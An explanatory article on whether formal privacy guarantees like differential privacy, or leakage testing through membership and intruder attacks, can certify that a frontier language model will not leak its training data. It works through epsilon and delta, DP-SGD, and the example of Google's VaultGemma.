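# Formal privacy guarantees and leakage testing: which can certify that a frontier model's training data will not leak?

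## What is a leak, and what would certifying against one mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the most capable ones, called frontier models, on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Much of that text comes from the web and includes names, addresses, medical histories and phone numbers. A trained model can memorize some of this text and reproduce it.

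Researchers have two ways to deal with that risk. They can set a mathematical limit on what the model may reveal and train it so that the limit holds; differential privacy is the best-known such limit. Or they can train the model first, attack it, and report how much it leaked. Both approaches are older than language models and come from statistical disclosure control, the field that statistical offices developed from the 1960s onwards to keep published data from exposing the people it describes.

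### How a phone number gets out

Suppose a plumber's web page gives a name and a mobile number, and a developer copies the page into a training corpus. A user might later type the first line of the page and get the rest back, including the number, or might simply ask for the plumber's number. The model might give the number under the wrong name, so that strangers call the plumber when trying to reach someone else. If an attacker can see the probabilities that the model assigns to text, the number can also leak without the model printing it. An attacker who knows only the name could try many candidate numbers and keep the one with the highest probability. An unusually high probability for the exact page would suggest that the page was in the corpus.

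A chatbot may give out a real phone number that did not come from its training data. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no deja de recomendar* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October that were meant for businesses, including an online pharmacy and a bicycle shop. Where Fernando could confirm the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash, and in one case OpenAI's ChatGPT. Because it kept happening, he began to doubt that the models were making the number up. The repetition is some evidence for his view, since random errors should produce many different numbers. But a model can also repeatedly generate the same made-up number, or the chatbot may be finding the number on a web page it looks up.

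ChatGPT probably looked up the phone number it gave a Gizmodo journalist. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for his own number and getting one he had used for many years. It appeared to come from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US agency in 2016, and Novak describes the chatbot as searching for it. If it did search, a model that had never trained on the PDF would have given the same answer, and no guarantee about training would have helped him.

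A leak (statisticians call it a disclosure) means learning something about a person or document in the training data, from the model or its outputs, that one could not have learned from the same model trained without that person's data or that document. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter definition, under which a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets anyone determine a confidential value more accurately than they could without it. *Statistical Data Privacy* (Slavković and Seeman, 2022) explains that nobody can meet this standard, because a release that reveals anything about a population also reveals something about its members. For example, publishing the link between smoking and lung cancer reveals something about every known smoker, including those who took no part in the research. Under the first definition this is not a leak, because removing any one smoker's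 data would not change the finding.

### Identity, attribute and membership

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, distinguish three kinds of disclosure. In identity disclosure, or re-identification, an attacker works out whom a released output belongs to. In attribute disclosure, the attacker learns, exactly or approximately, a confidential value for a person, such as their income or diagnosis. In membership disclosure, the attacker learns only that a person's data were used. They consider attribute disclosure the most serious and think the other two harm privacy only when they lead to it.

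Verbatim reproduction can amount to any of these, depending on the text. If the model prints the plumber's name and number together, that is attribute disclosure. It is also membership disclosure, because a model is unlikely to produce the right digits by chance. If it prints an unsigned forum post about an illness, with enough detail for a colleague to recognise the writer, that is identity disclosure, and it also reveals the diagnosis. Reproducing a paragraph of a standard software licence shows only that the licence was in the corpus, which anyone would already have assumed.

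Researchers disagree about how much membership matters by itself. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) calls it weaker than the other two, unless everyone in the training data shares a sensitive condition, in which case membership reveals the condition. The usual example is a model trained only on the records of HIV patients. Outside such cases, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that the target can usually deny the finding, because the detected record may belong to someone else with the same age, sex and postcode. The target loses that defence if the training data cover a whole population, but then everyone is a member and there is nothing to discover.

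The argument is good for the models they reviewed, which sort records or images into classes, but it seems weaker for text. Two people may share an age and a postcode, but they are unlikely to share both a name and a mobile number. The plumber could still deny that any particular page was in the corpus, since a dozen directory sites may carry the same listing.

### Protect, measure, repeat

Statistical offices took up the problem under public pressure. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, recounts the opposition to censuses in Europe from the 1960s, which was so strong in the Netherlands that the country held its last traditional census in 1971. Ex-post control, as Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) call it in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, is still the dominant method among the offices. The office alters the data, for example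 by suppressing values, coarsening them or adding noise, and chooses the settings by judgement so that the data stay useful. It then measures the remaining risk. If the risk is too high, it tightens the settings or adds another method, and measures again.

Record linkage is one way to measure re-identification risk. Direct identifiers such as names and passport numbers must be removed before any release, but quasi-identifiers usually stay in because analysts need them. These are details such as age, sex, job and postcode that may identify someone in combination, though not individually. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer also class landline numbers as quasi-identifiers, so a leaked phone number can help someone re-identify its owner in other data. The tester uses the quasi-identifiers to match the released file to one with names, then counts the correct matches. If 40 of 1,000 records link correctly,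 the measured risk is 4%. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite an estimate that just three details, ZIP code, birth date and sex, together single out 87% of the US population.

The measured figure depends on what the tester assumes the intruder knows. Statisticians misjudged this in the 1980s, when, as Shlomo recalls, they thought that releasing only a sample of the population was enough protection. A sample does offer some protection. If only one person in it has a certain combination of age, job and district, but four people in the country do, a match to that record has a one in four chance of being correct. If that person is also unique in the country, the match is certain. An office can also assume the worst case, in which the intruder has every outside file that exists. Liu (2020), in *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy*, objects that this worst case covers only the present, since a future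 intruder may have files that do not exist yet.

Intruder testing is more direct, and more expensive. A team plays the attacker, in four stages:

1. It gathers information about real people, typically by searching the internet. In one test that Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe, this covered 100 people and took about three person-months; the testers then ran a second attack with data bought from a commercial broker.
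2. It makes the gathered information comparable with the target data. A job title from social media, for instance, has to become one of the dataset's occupation codes.
3. It carries out the attack, looking for evidence for and against each possible match.
4. It verifies the matches, preferably through someone who did not make them.

No match is certain before that last stage, because the dataset may include someone else with the same recorded attributes as the target, or may not include the target at all. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer recommend the exercise only for new kinds of data, where the usual risk measures are hard to calibrate, because of its cost.

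A language model is arguably such a case, and the same stages apply. A team could collect the names and numbers of 100 tradespeople, turn them into prompts, query the model, and check the hits against the corpus. The last step is difficult for an outsider because it requires access to the corpus. Without that access, the team is in Fernando's position, with a correct number but only a guess about where it came from.

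### A condition fixed in advance

Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1990s and reversed the order. They first state a condition with a parameter, then release only what satisfies the condition. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call this approach ex-ante control and the condition a privacy model, a term unrelated to language models. The privacy model puts an upper bound on at least one kind of disclosure, so in principle nobody has to measure the risk afterwards.

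The earliest was k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced in 1998. It requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in the released table to occur in at least k records. Here is an invented table with k = 3, in which the publisher has coarsened exact ages into decades and cut the last two digits from the postcodes:

| Record | Age | Postcode | Salary (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
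| 1 | 30–39 | 080xx | 24,000 |
| 2 | 30–39 | 080xx | 41,000 |
| 3 | 30–39 | 080xx | 67,000 |
| 4 | 50–59 | 430xx | 38,000 |
| 5 | 50–59 | 430xx | 38,000 |
| 6 | 50–59 | 430xx | 38,000 |

Suppose an intruder knows that a neighbour is in the table, is 36 years old and lives in postcode 08025. If three records fit, the intruder has a 1/3 chance of guessing the right one. In general, if at least k records fit, the chance is at most 1/k. This limit can be calculated without running an attack.

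Suppose instead that the neighbour is 55 and lives in 43004. Three records again fit, and the intruder cannot tell which is the neighbour's. But all three show a salary of €38,000, so the intruder learns the neighbour's salary even though the bound on identity disclosure holds.

Later privacy models try to close this gap. One of them, l-diversity, requires at least l well-represented values of the confidential attribute within each group, which rules out records 4 to 6. But Liu points out that if the members of a group have three different stomach diseases, an intruder still learns that the target has a stomach disease. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez show that diversity can even increase disclosure. If 1% of a population has a disease and the publisher forms a group that is half positive and half negative, the intruder's estimate that any given member is ill rises from 1% to 50%. Another refinement,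 t-closeness, addresses this by requiring the distribution of values in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table, though a larger t gives a weaker guarantee.

All of these require someone to decide which columns an intruder might know, which is hard even for a census table. A web corpus has no columns, and almost any phrase in it could identify somebody. This is a large part of why researchers working on language models have turned to a different privacy model.

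Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, assumes nothing about what the attacker knows. It requires the release process to be randomized, and it limits how much including or excluding any one person's data can change the probability of any result. The limit holds whatever the attacker already knows or finds out years later, because that outside knowledge is the same whether or not the person's data were included. An attacker also can't weaken the limit by processing the output further. But the limit covers only the additional leak, so if the plumber's number is on a dozen other sites, differential privacy does nothing about those copies. The strength of the limit depends on its parameters, and it can be so loose that it guarantees very little.

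### What a certificate has to contain

A useful certificate for a frontier model is a stated bound on leakage that someone other than the developer can check. It must specify what is protected, what kind of disclosure it covers, and the numerical limit. "The model protects personal data" is too vague to check. A usable claim would be that for any phone number appearing on a single page of the corpus, an attacker's chance of recovering it is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than it would be against a model trained without that page.

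The certificate must also state which attackers it covers. Someone typing into a chat window has far less information about the model than someone who holds a copy of its internal parameters, and an attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as their access. The certificate must state its assumptions too. The phone-number claim assumes that the number appears "on a single page", and copied listings would violate that assumption. Another assumption is that the developer really ran the training procedure it describes.

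Finally, an outsider needs some way to check. Slavković and Seeman point out that the older methods make this difficult, because an office often cannot publish exactly how it altered the data without helping an intruder undo the changes. A differentially private method stays safe when its full description is public, so outsiders can check the mathematics, though not whether the developer followed the description.

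The small salary table meets these standards fairly well. The claimed re-identification risk is at most 1/3 for attackers who know age and postcode, and anyone can check the condition by counting rows. Even a very good intruder test does worse. Suppose a team tries to re-identify 100 people in a 3-anonymous dataset and succeeds with three. This shows that an attacker can succeed at least 3% of the time against similar targets, but a cleverer team, or the same team with a better file, might have managed 20%. Slavković and Seeman say that theoretical models can give an upper bound on the risk, while attempted attacks give a lower bound.

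A certificate against leakage must show that no attacker within a stated range can do better than some bound X. This covers attackers who haven't thought of their method yet, and it fails only if an assumption or the proof is wrong. Testing may produce the same X, but it shows only that particular people with particular tools did no better. Adding more attacks doesn't turn that result into a certificate unless there is a separate reason to think the list of attacks is complete.

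Attacks can still expose a guarantee that was never true, which proofs cannot do. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez discuss an example from k-anonymity. If a publisher coarsens each record by the least amount that satisfies the condition, an attacker who knows the scheme of categories can sometimes undo part of the coarsening. The table then passes the row count, but the 1/k promise fails. They reply that publishers very rarely coarsen data in this minimal way, and they propose defining the privacy model by the promise itself, so that the chance of a correct link must be at most 1/k whatever outside file the intruder holds. This repairs the definition but makes compliance harder for an outsider to check, because counting rows is no longer enough.

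## What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a condition on the procedure that produces a release, so an outsider cannot verify it by inspecting the release alone. K-anonymity, by contrast, can be checked in the released table. A private training run and an ordinary one could in principle end with exactly the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but only the private run would have the guarantee.

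The procedure also has to be random. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a census example. Jessie is a 52-year-old woman, and the census office wants to publish how many 52-year-old women it counted. The count is 523 with Jessie's record and 522 without it. A reader who already knows about the other 522 learns her age from the count, while a stranger learns almost nothing, and the office cannot know what every reader already knows. If the office adds random noise to the count before publishing it, the published figure could be 523 with or without Jessie's record. Statisticians can calculate how likely that figure is in each case and compare the two likelihoods without assuming anything about the reader.

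### The definition, term by term

A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, read "epsilon, delta", if for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, and every set E of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

For a language model, M is the whole training procedure and its output is the final weights. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single privacy unit, which may be a person, a document or a passage of text. Depending on the version of the definition, one dataset either lacks that unit or has another in its place. The probabilities come only from the random draws inside M. The data are treated as fixed, and may be the worst case an adversary could choose.

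E can be any collection of outputs, for instance all the weights with which the model would correctly complete the plumber's web page. The inequality must hold for every collection, including those corresponding to attacks nobody has invented yet. The factor e^ε limits how much more likely the collection may become when the unit is present. D and D′ can swap places, so the same factor limits how much less likely it may become. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. δ is a small extra allowance added to this limit. If ε and δ are both 0, no unit affects the output, and the model learns nothing from its data.

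Randomized response is one of the simplest procedures that satisfy the definition. In the version that Kifer and colleagues describe, the procedure reports whether Jessie has a cancer record, and gives the false answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 2 that is 12%, so the answer is true 88% of the time. A "yes" is then 7.4 times as likely if she has the record as if she doesn't, which is the most the definition allows. A developer can therefore quote ε = 2 for a procedure that does little to keep her record secret.

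### What epsilon = 2 allows

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters, trained with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The next three calculations omit δ because a value that small barely changes them.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a sequence was in the corpus. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of getting this model with the sequence in the corpus to the probability of getting it without. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, which is 7.4 at ε = 2. An attacker who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can therefore reach at most 7.4 to 1, or 88%. One who starts at 1% can reach at most 6.9%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma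 and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the largest possible increase in the attacker's probability. At ε = 2, that increase is from 27% to 73%.

The same cap limits any test for membership. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of sequences that were not in the corpus. The models for which the test flags a given sequence form one of the sets E, so adding the sequence to the corpus makes a flag at most 7.4 times as likely. The test therefore finds at most 7.4% of the members.

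Suppose one sequence contains a nine-digit number, chosen uniformly at random, that appears nowhere else. A model trained without that sequence holds no information about the number, so any guess based on the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. Adding the sequence can multiply that chance by at most 7.4, to 7.4 in a billion. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for every attack named in its title, the chance of success is at most e^ε times the attacker's chance without the release, plus δ.

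Real phone numbers are less random. If an attacker knows all but the last four digits of the plumber's number, a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and the bound on the attacker's chance of success is 7.4 in 10,000. That would satisfy a certificate that limits the rise in this chance to 0.1 percentage points, provided the number appears in only one sequence. With only three digits missing, the chance could rise from 0.1% to 0.74%, and the certificate would fail.

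All these bounds hold against an attacker who knows every other sequence in the corpus and has unlimited computing power. Actual attackers know much less, so the bounds probably overstate what they can do.

### What delta allows

Delta adds to each bound. VaultGemma's δ raises the maximum chance of guessing the nine-digit number from 7.4 to 7.5 in a billion. A δ of 10⁻⁵, which is common in research on smaller datasets, raises it to about 10,000 in a billion, and ε then hardly affects the bound.

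An extreme example from Kifer and colleagues shows how much exposure the allowance δ can permit. Suppose an office publishes m of its n records, chosen at random and unaltered. It exposes each person completely with probability m/n, and otherwise reveals nothing about them. That satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = m/n. An office with a million records could publish one of them and truthfully report δ = 10⁻⁶, although it exposes somebody every time. This is a good reason to set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

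VaultGemma's δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of training sequences, which is roughly 13 billion (13 trillion tokens). The published ε and δ alone would therefore allow a procedure that prints about one whole sequence verbatim. VaultGemma's training procedure adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, which does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but a reader has to know the procedure to rule that failure out.

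Kazan and colleagues point out that some procedures satisfy the definition of differential privacy and still break the ε limit with a probability greater than δ. It is therefore wrong to read δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails, which is how de Fondeville (2026), at the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, describes it in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*. Kazan and colleagues can prove that the ε limit holds almost unchanged if one accepts a failure probability well above δ. With VaultGemma's parameters, the 88% ceiling holds for any given sequence except with a probability of at most one in a million.

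### Later attacks and repeated use of the data

Once training is over, nothing anyone does with the weights can weaken the bound unless they go back to the training data. This property is called post-processing, and it follows directly from the definition. For any result of an attack, such as printing the plumber's number, the weights that lead to it form one of the sets E, and the inequality holds for every such set.

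So the bound holds against an ordinary chat user, someone with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals), and a thief who copies the weights and studies them for ten years. The number of questions they ask makes no difference, because all the answers come from the same weights. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing phone numbers gives no such guarantee, because the thief can remove it.

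The post-processing guarantee no longer applies once someone uses the training data again. If the developer trains the model further on the same documents without differential privacy, the original bound does not cover the resulting model.

Each differentially private use of the same data adds to the total privacy loss, which composition theorems bound. In the simplest theorem, the epsilons add up and so do the deltas. If a developer trains two models on one corpus at ε = 2 each, an attacker who has both faces a combined ε of 4. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the corpus could then become at most 98% sure, compared with 88% for one model. This matters for a company that releases several models a year trained on largely the same text, because a certificate for one model would not show the total.

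Over many small steps, the total ε grows more slowly than the sum of the steps' ε values. Some outputs suggest that the unit was present and others that it was absent, so the evidence partly cancels. By the advanced composition theorem that Kazan and colleagues set out, a hundred steps at ε = 0.1 come to about 5.9 instead of 10, in exchange for a δ of 10⁻⁵. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps. Developers who use DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, calculate the total with programs called privacy accountants, which give tighter bounds than either composition theorem.

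### Reporting the whole curve

A single pair of ε and δ describes most private training runs poorly. Every membership test trades false positives against missed members. The trade-off curve shows the share of members that the best possible test would miss at each false positive rate. A single pair gives only a rough lower bound on this curve, made of straight lines. The true curve for DP-SGD usually lies well above that bound, so the best test misses more members than the bound implies.

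Gaussian differential privacy describes the curve with one number, μ (mu), which is the distance between the centres of two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling whether a unit was in the data is at least as hard as telling which of the two bell curves a single number was drawn from. A test with false positive rate α then misses at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ) of the members, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

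According to Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.5 when the noise is Gaussian. The two descriptions of the same procedure put quite different ceilings on what a test can find:

| False positive rate | Most members a test can find, given ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | Most members a test can find, given μ = 0.5 |
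|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 74% | 22% |
| 50% | 93% | 69% |

The gap can be even wider. For an image classifier trained at ε = 8, Gomez and colleagues calculate that a test with 10% false positives finds at most 61% of training-set members. Using only ε and δ, the ceiling would be 99.95%. (Whether such a large ε protects anyone in practice is a separate dispute.) Ranking procedures by ε and δ can also put them in the wrong order. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

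Kulynych and colleagues find that developers who use the full curve to set the noise need about 20% less of it for the same level of risk. In one text-classification task, the reduction raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

However, a single published pair isn't enough for an outsider to work out μ. The procedure may have no finite μ at all, because it may behave like the office that publishes one record in a million. Gomez and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that the Gaussian description fits well if training takes at least 400 steps and the noise multiplier (the spread of the noise relative to the most that one example can contribute) is at least 2. VaultGemma's multiplier was about 0.61, which falls outside this rule, so someone would have to compute its curve to find out how far the real ceiling lies below 7.4%.

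### Risk compared with what?

Statisticians do not agree on what disclosure risk is. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) compares three frameworks, and a story from Dwork (2011) shows how they differ. Mary smokes. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and her insurance premiums go up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her insurer put her chance of lung cancer at 2% before the study and 15% afterwards.

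Absolute disclosure risk is the attacker's final probability, which here is 15%. A prior-to-posterior comparison measures the rise to 15% from the 2% before the study. A counterfactual comparison measures the difference between 15% and the probability the insurer would have reached from the same study without Mary's record. If thousands of other people took part, that probability is also about 15%, so the counterfactual risk is close to zero, and her premiums would have gone up even if she had not taken part.

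In general, differential privacy bounds only the counterfactual risk, because its inequality compares a run that includes the unit with a run that doesn't. It can't cap absolute risk, since a neighbour who is already 95% sure of something about Mary will still be 95% sure after a release of pure noise. It also can't cap how much a release changes someone's beliefs. A true finding about smokers, for example, may shift beliefs about every smoker by any amount.

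*Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) does derive a cap on the ratio of posterior to prior, e^(2ε), or about 55 at ε = 2, by assuming that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else's records do not depend on whether the target is included or on what the target's record contains. Without this assumption, general knowledge gained from the model can make the ratio arbitrarily large. The rise from 50% to 88% is also a prior-to-posterior figure. It holds because the attacker in that calculation already knows every other record and so has no general knowledge left to gain.

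Critics object that people care about their absolute risk, meaning the level it ends up at. Hotz and several co-authors take this view and called for a moratorium on differential privacy. In reply, Jarmin and colleagues accept that a tenfold rise in an attacker's confidence may be tolerable from 0.01% but less so from a higher starting point, which concedes part of the objection. Kazan and Reiter's method takes this into account. An agency decides how large an increase it will tolerate at each starting level, for example tenfold from 0.1% but only 1.2-fold from 40%, and then calculates the largest ε that respects all its limits.

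In 2010, 89% of Montana's population was white, so anyone could guess a Montanan's race with 89% accuracy. An office that judged disclosure by absolute risk would have to treat this as a disclosure and suppress the state's basic demographic figures. Readers who knew why offices suppress such figures could then infer that the state was homogeneous.

Jarmin and colleagues conclude that no measure of risk can meet all reasonable requirements at once. Two of the 13 requirements they list conflict. One is that a measure should allow releases that accurately support any number of analyses, chosen later. The other is that it should count a release as high-risk if someone can reconstruct the confidential data from it. But a release that answers arbitrarily many questions accurately is mathematically equivalent to the data. By the same reasoning, a language model that could accurately answer every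 question about its corpus would amount to a copy of the corpus.

By their count, the counterfactual framework meets nine of the 13 requirements and prior-to-posterior comparison meets eight. Absolute risk meets three, or only one if the attacker must also link a record to a name. The authors chose the requirements themselves, and most worked at the US Census Bureau, which had already adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. The counterfactual framework's narrow lead over prior-to-posterior comparison is due to composition, but anyone who trains several models on one corpus needs that property.

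### What differential privacy does not promise

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork tells the person whose data a study uses that "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". This is an idealization for any ε above zero. At ε = 2, for example, one unit of data can make an outcome up to 7.4 times as likely. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) partly to help organizations judge vendors' claims, and gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible. The definition of differential privacy does not support that guarantee, because it limits only how much an attacker's chances improve, and those chances may already have been good.

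Differential privacy also does not keep a fact secret if the fact appears in many units, like the plumber's number on its dozen directory sites. The model can then learn the fact much as it learns that smoking causes cancer. How quickly the protection weakens with repetition depends on the developer's choice of unit.

Differential privacy does not protect data that the developer used outside the private computation. VaultGemma uses the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as earlier Google models. Google built that tokenizer without differential privacy, so the guarantee does not cover anything its vocabulary reveals about the text used to build it.

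The guarantee leaves much more uncovered when a developer trains a model on web text in the ordinary way and applies differential privacy only to fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller dataset. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The model may already have memorized personal details from the web text, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. The guarantee also does not cover web pages that a chatbot looks up while answering.

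## Can a large language model be trained with such a guarantee?

It can, at a small scale. VaultGemma, with one billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model publicly trained from scratch with differential privacy. On standard benchmarks it performs roughly as well as a model of similar size from 2019. Google trained it with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), and most of the obstacles to going further come from how that algorithm works.

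### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's predictions on that text. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the predictions, then repeats with another batch. Nothing limits how much one sequence contributes to the gradient. If the plumber's page is unlike anything else in its batch, its gradient may be very large and push the model strongly towards reproducing the page.

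DP-SGD limits each sequence's pull and then covers it with noise. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, describe a step as four operations. With VaultGemma's numbers, they are:

1. Sampling. Each sequence enters the batch with the same small probability, about 1 in 24,500, independently of the others. Batches therefore vary in size, around an average of 517,989 sequences.
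2. Clipping. The program calculates a separate gradient for each sequence in the batch and measures its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, the program shrinks the whole gradient to length C.
3. Adding noise. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number from a bell curve to each of the billion entries, and divides by the average batch size. The standard deviation of the noise is C times the noise multiplier, 0.614.
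4. Updating. A standard optimizer changes the weights, using only the noisy average.

Removing the plumber's sequence changes the sum in the third operation by a vector of length at most C, however strange the page is. The noise also scales with C, so the privacy calculation depends only on the sampling probability, the noise multiplier and the number of steps. C still affects learning, because a low limit shrinks the gradients that carry the most information.

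### From 100,000 steps to one epsilon

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the plumber's sequence was in the corpus. Only the direction of the sequence's own clipped gradient matters, and along it each step reduces to one random number, measured in units of C. If the corpus lacks the sequence, the number comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.614. If the corpus contains it, the number comes from the same curve except in about one in every 24,500 steps, when the sequence is in the batch and the curve is, in the worst case, centred on 1.

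The privacy accountant calculates how much evidence these numbers can give. For each possible number, it divides the probability with the sequence by the probability without it. These ratios multiply from step to step, so their logarithms add, and the accountant computes the distribution of the total after 100,000 steps. That distribution determines the smallest δ that satisfies the definition for any chosen ε. VaultGemma's published pair, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, is one point on the curve of δ against ε.

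Much of the protection comes from the sampling. On average, a sequence takes part in about four of the 100,000 steps. ε is 2 because the attacker doesn't know which four, and the same noise would give an ε of about 25 at the same δ if the attacker did.

According to the company's *VaultGemma* announcement, Google's engineers first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee with the least noise. Random sampling produces batches of varying size, but the hardware runs fastest when the size is fixed. The 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per update, so each update had room for 524,288 sequences. The program would have dropped any sequences beyond that limit, and it filled unused space with padding, which took up less than 2% of the batch.

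The accounting assumes that the attacker has seen the noisy average from every step. An attacker who has only the final weights has less information, so the actual leakage may be smaller than the stated ε allows.

### Why the batches are so large

For a given multiplier, the noise added to the sum doesn't depend on the batch size. The program then divides the noisy sum by the batch size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. Across a billion weights, VaultGemma's noise is a vector about 19,400 times as long as C. After the division, it would be 19 times as long as the largest possible signal with a batch of 1,000, but it is less than 4% as long with a batch of 517,989. The real signal is shorter than its maximum because gradients from different texts partly cancel. A smaller batch would allow a smaller multiplier, since each sequence would be used less often, but the reduction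 would be far too small to compensate.

The main drawback is the extra compute. VaultGemma's training run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through its 13-trillion-token corpus. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule for ordinary training is 20. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters under the ordinary rule. Clipping a separate gradient for every sequence also adds work, but McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, estimate that efficient code keeps this overhead small compared with the rest of the compute.

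Large batches also require a large corpus. Doubling the batch size doubles how often each sequence is used, and at some point the extra noise needed to hide that use cancels the benefit. McKenna and colleagues find that increasing just one of batch size, corpus size or ε brings diminishing returns. Increasing the batch size together with either ε or the corpus size keeps reducing the noise.

### VaultGemma's scores

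Google trained VaultGemma on the data mixture it had used for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2: mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. The team cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens to save compute, which it spent on larger batches. The *VaultGemma* report compares the result with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

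| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, open answers) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs at the level non-private models reached roughly five years earlier. That seems slightly generous, because GPT-2 was six years old when VaultGemma came out and clearly beats it on HellaSwag, though GPT-2 is also 50% larger.

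Privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, which has a newer architecture and training recipe. The VaultGemma report doesn't include the fairer comparison, with a one-billion-parameter model that has the same architecture, data and compute as VaultGemma but is trained without clipping or noise. Still, the gap is large, and VaultGemma gets fewer than a third as many TriviaQA answers right as Gemma 3.

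### What the scaling laws imply for larger models

Developers choose the size of a training run with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) and are fitted to many small runs. McKenna and colleagues fitted such laws for private training. They trained versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in masked words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, and tried 18 noise levels for each size. They used a privacy accountant to work out which combinations of corpus, batch size, number of steps and ε would lead to each noise level.

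Ordinary scaling laws are a poor guide to private training. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, a range that includes VaultGemma's 53,000. Even with a very loose guarantee of ε = 1,000, the best allocation of compute is more like the one at ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training.

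Private training also has a point beyond which more compute brings little or no benefit. These are the paper's estimates of that point for ε = 4, where each person contributes one sequence:

| People in the data | Useful compute (operations) | Best model size (parameters) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.81 |
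| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 1.23 |

At that point, a developer who wants a better model needs more data or a higher ε. In ordinary training, more compute continues to improve the model even at very large scales.

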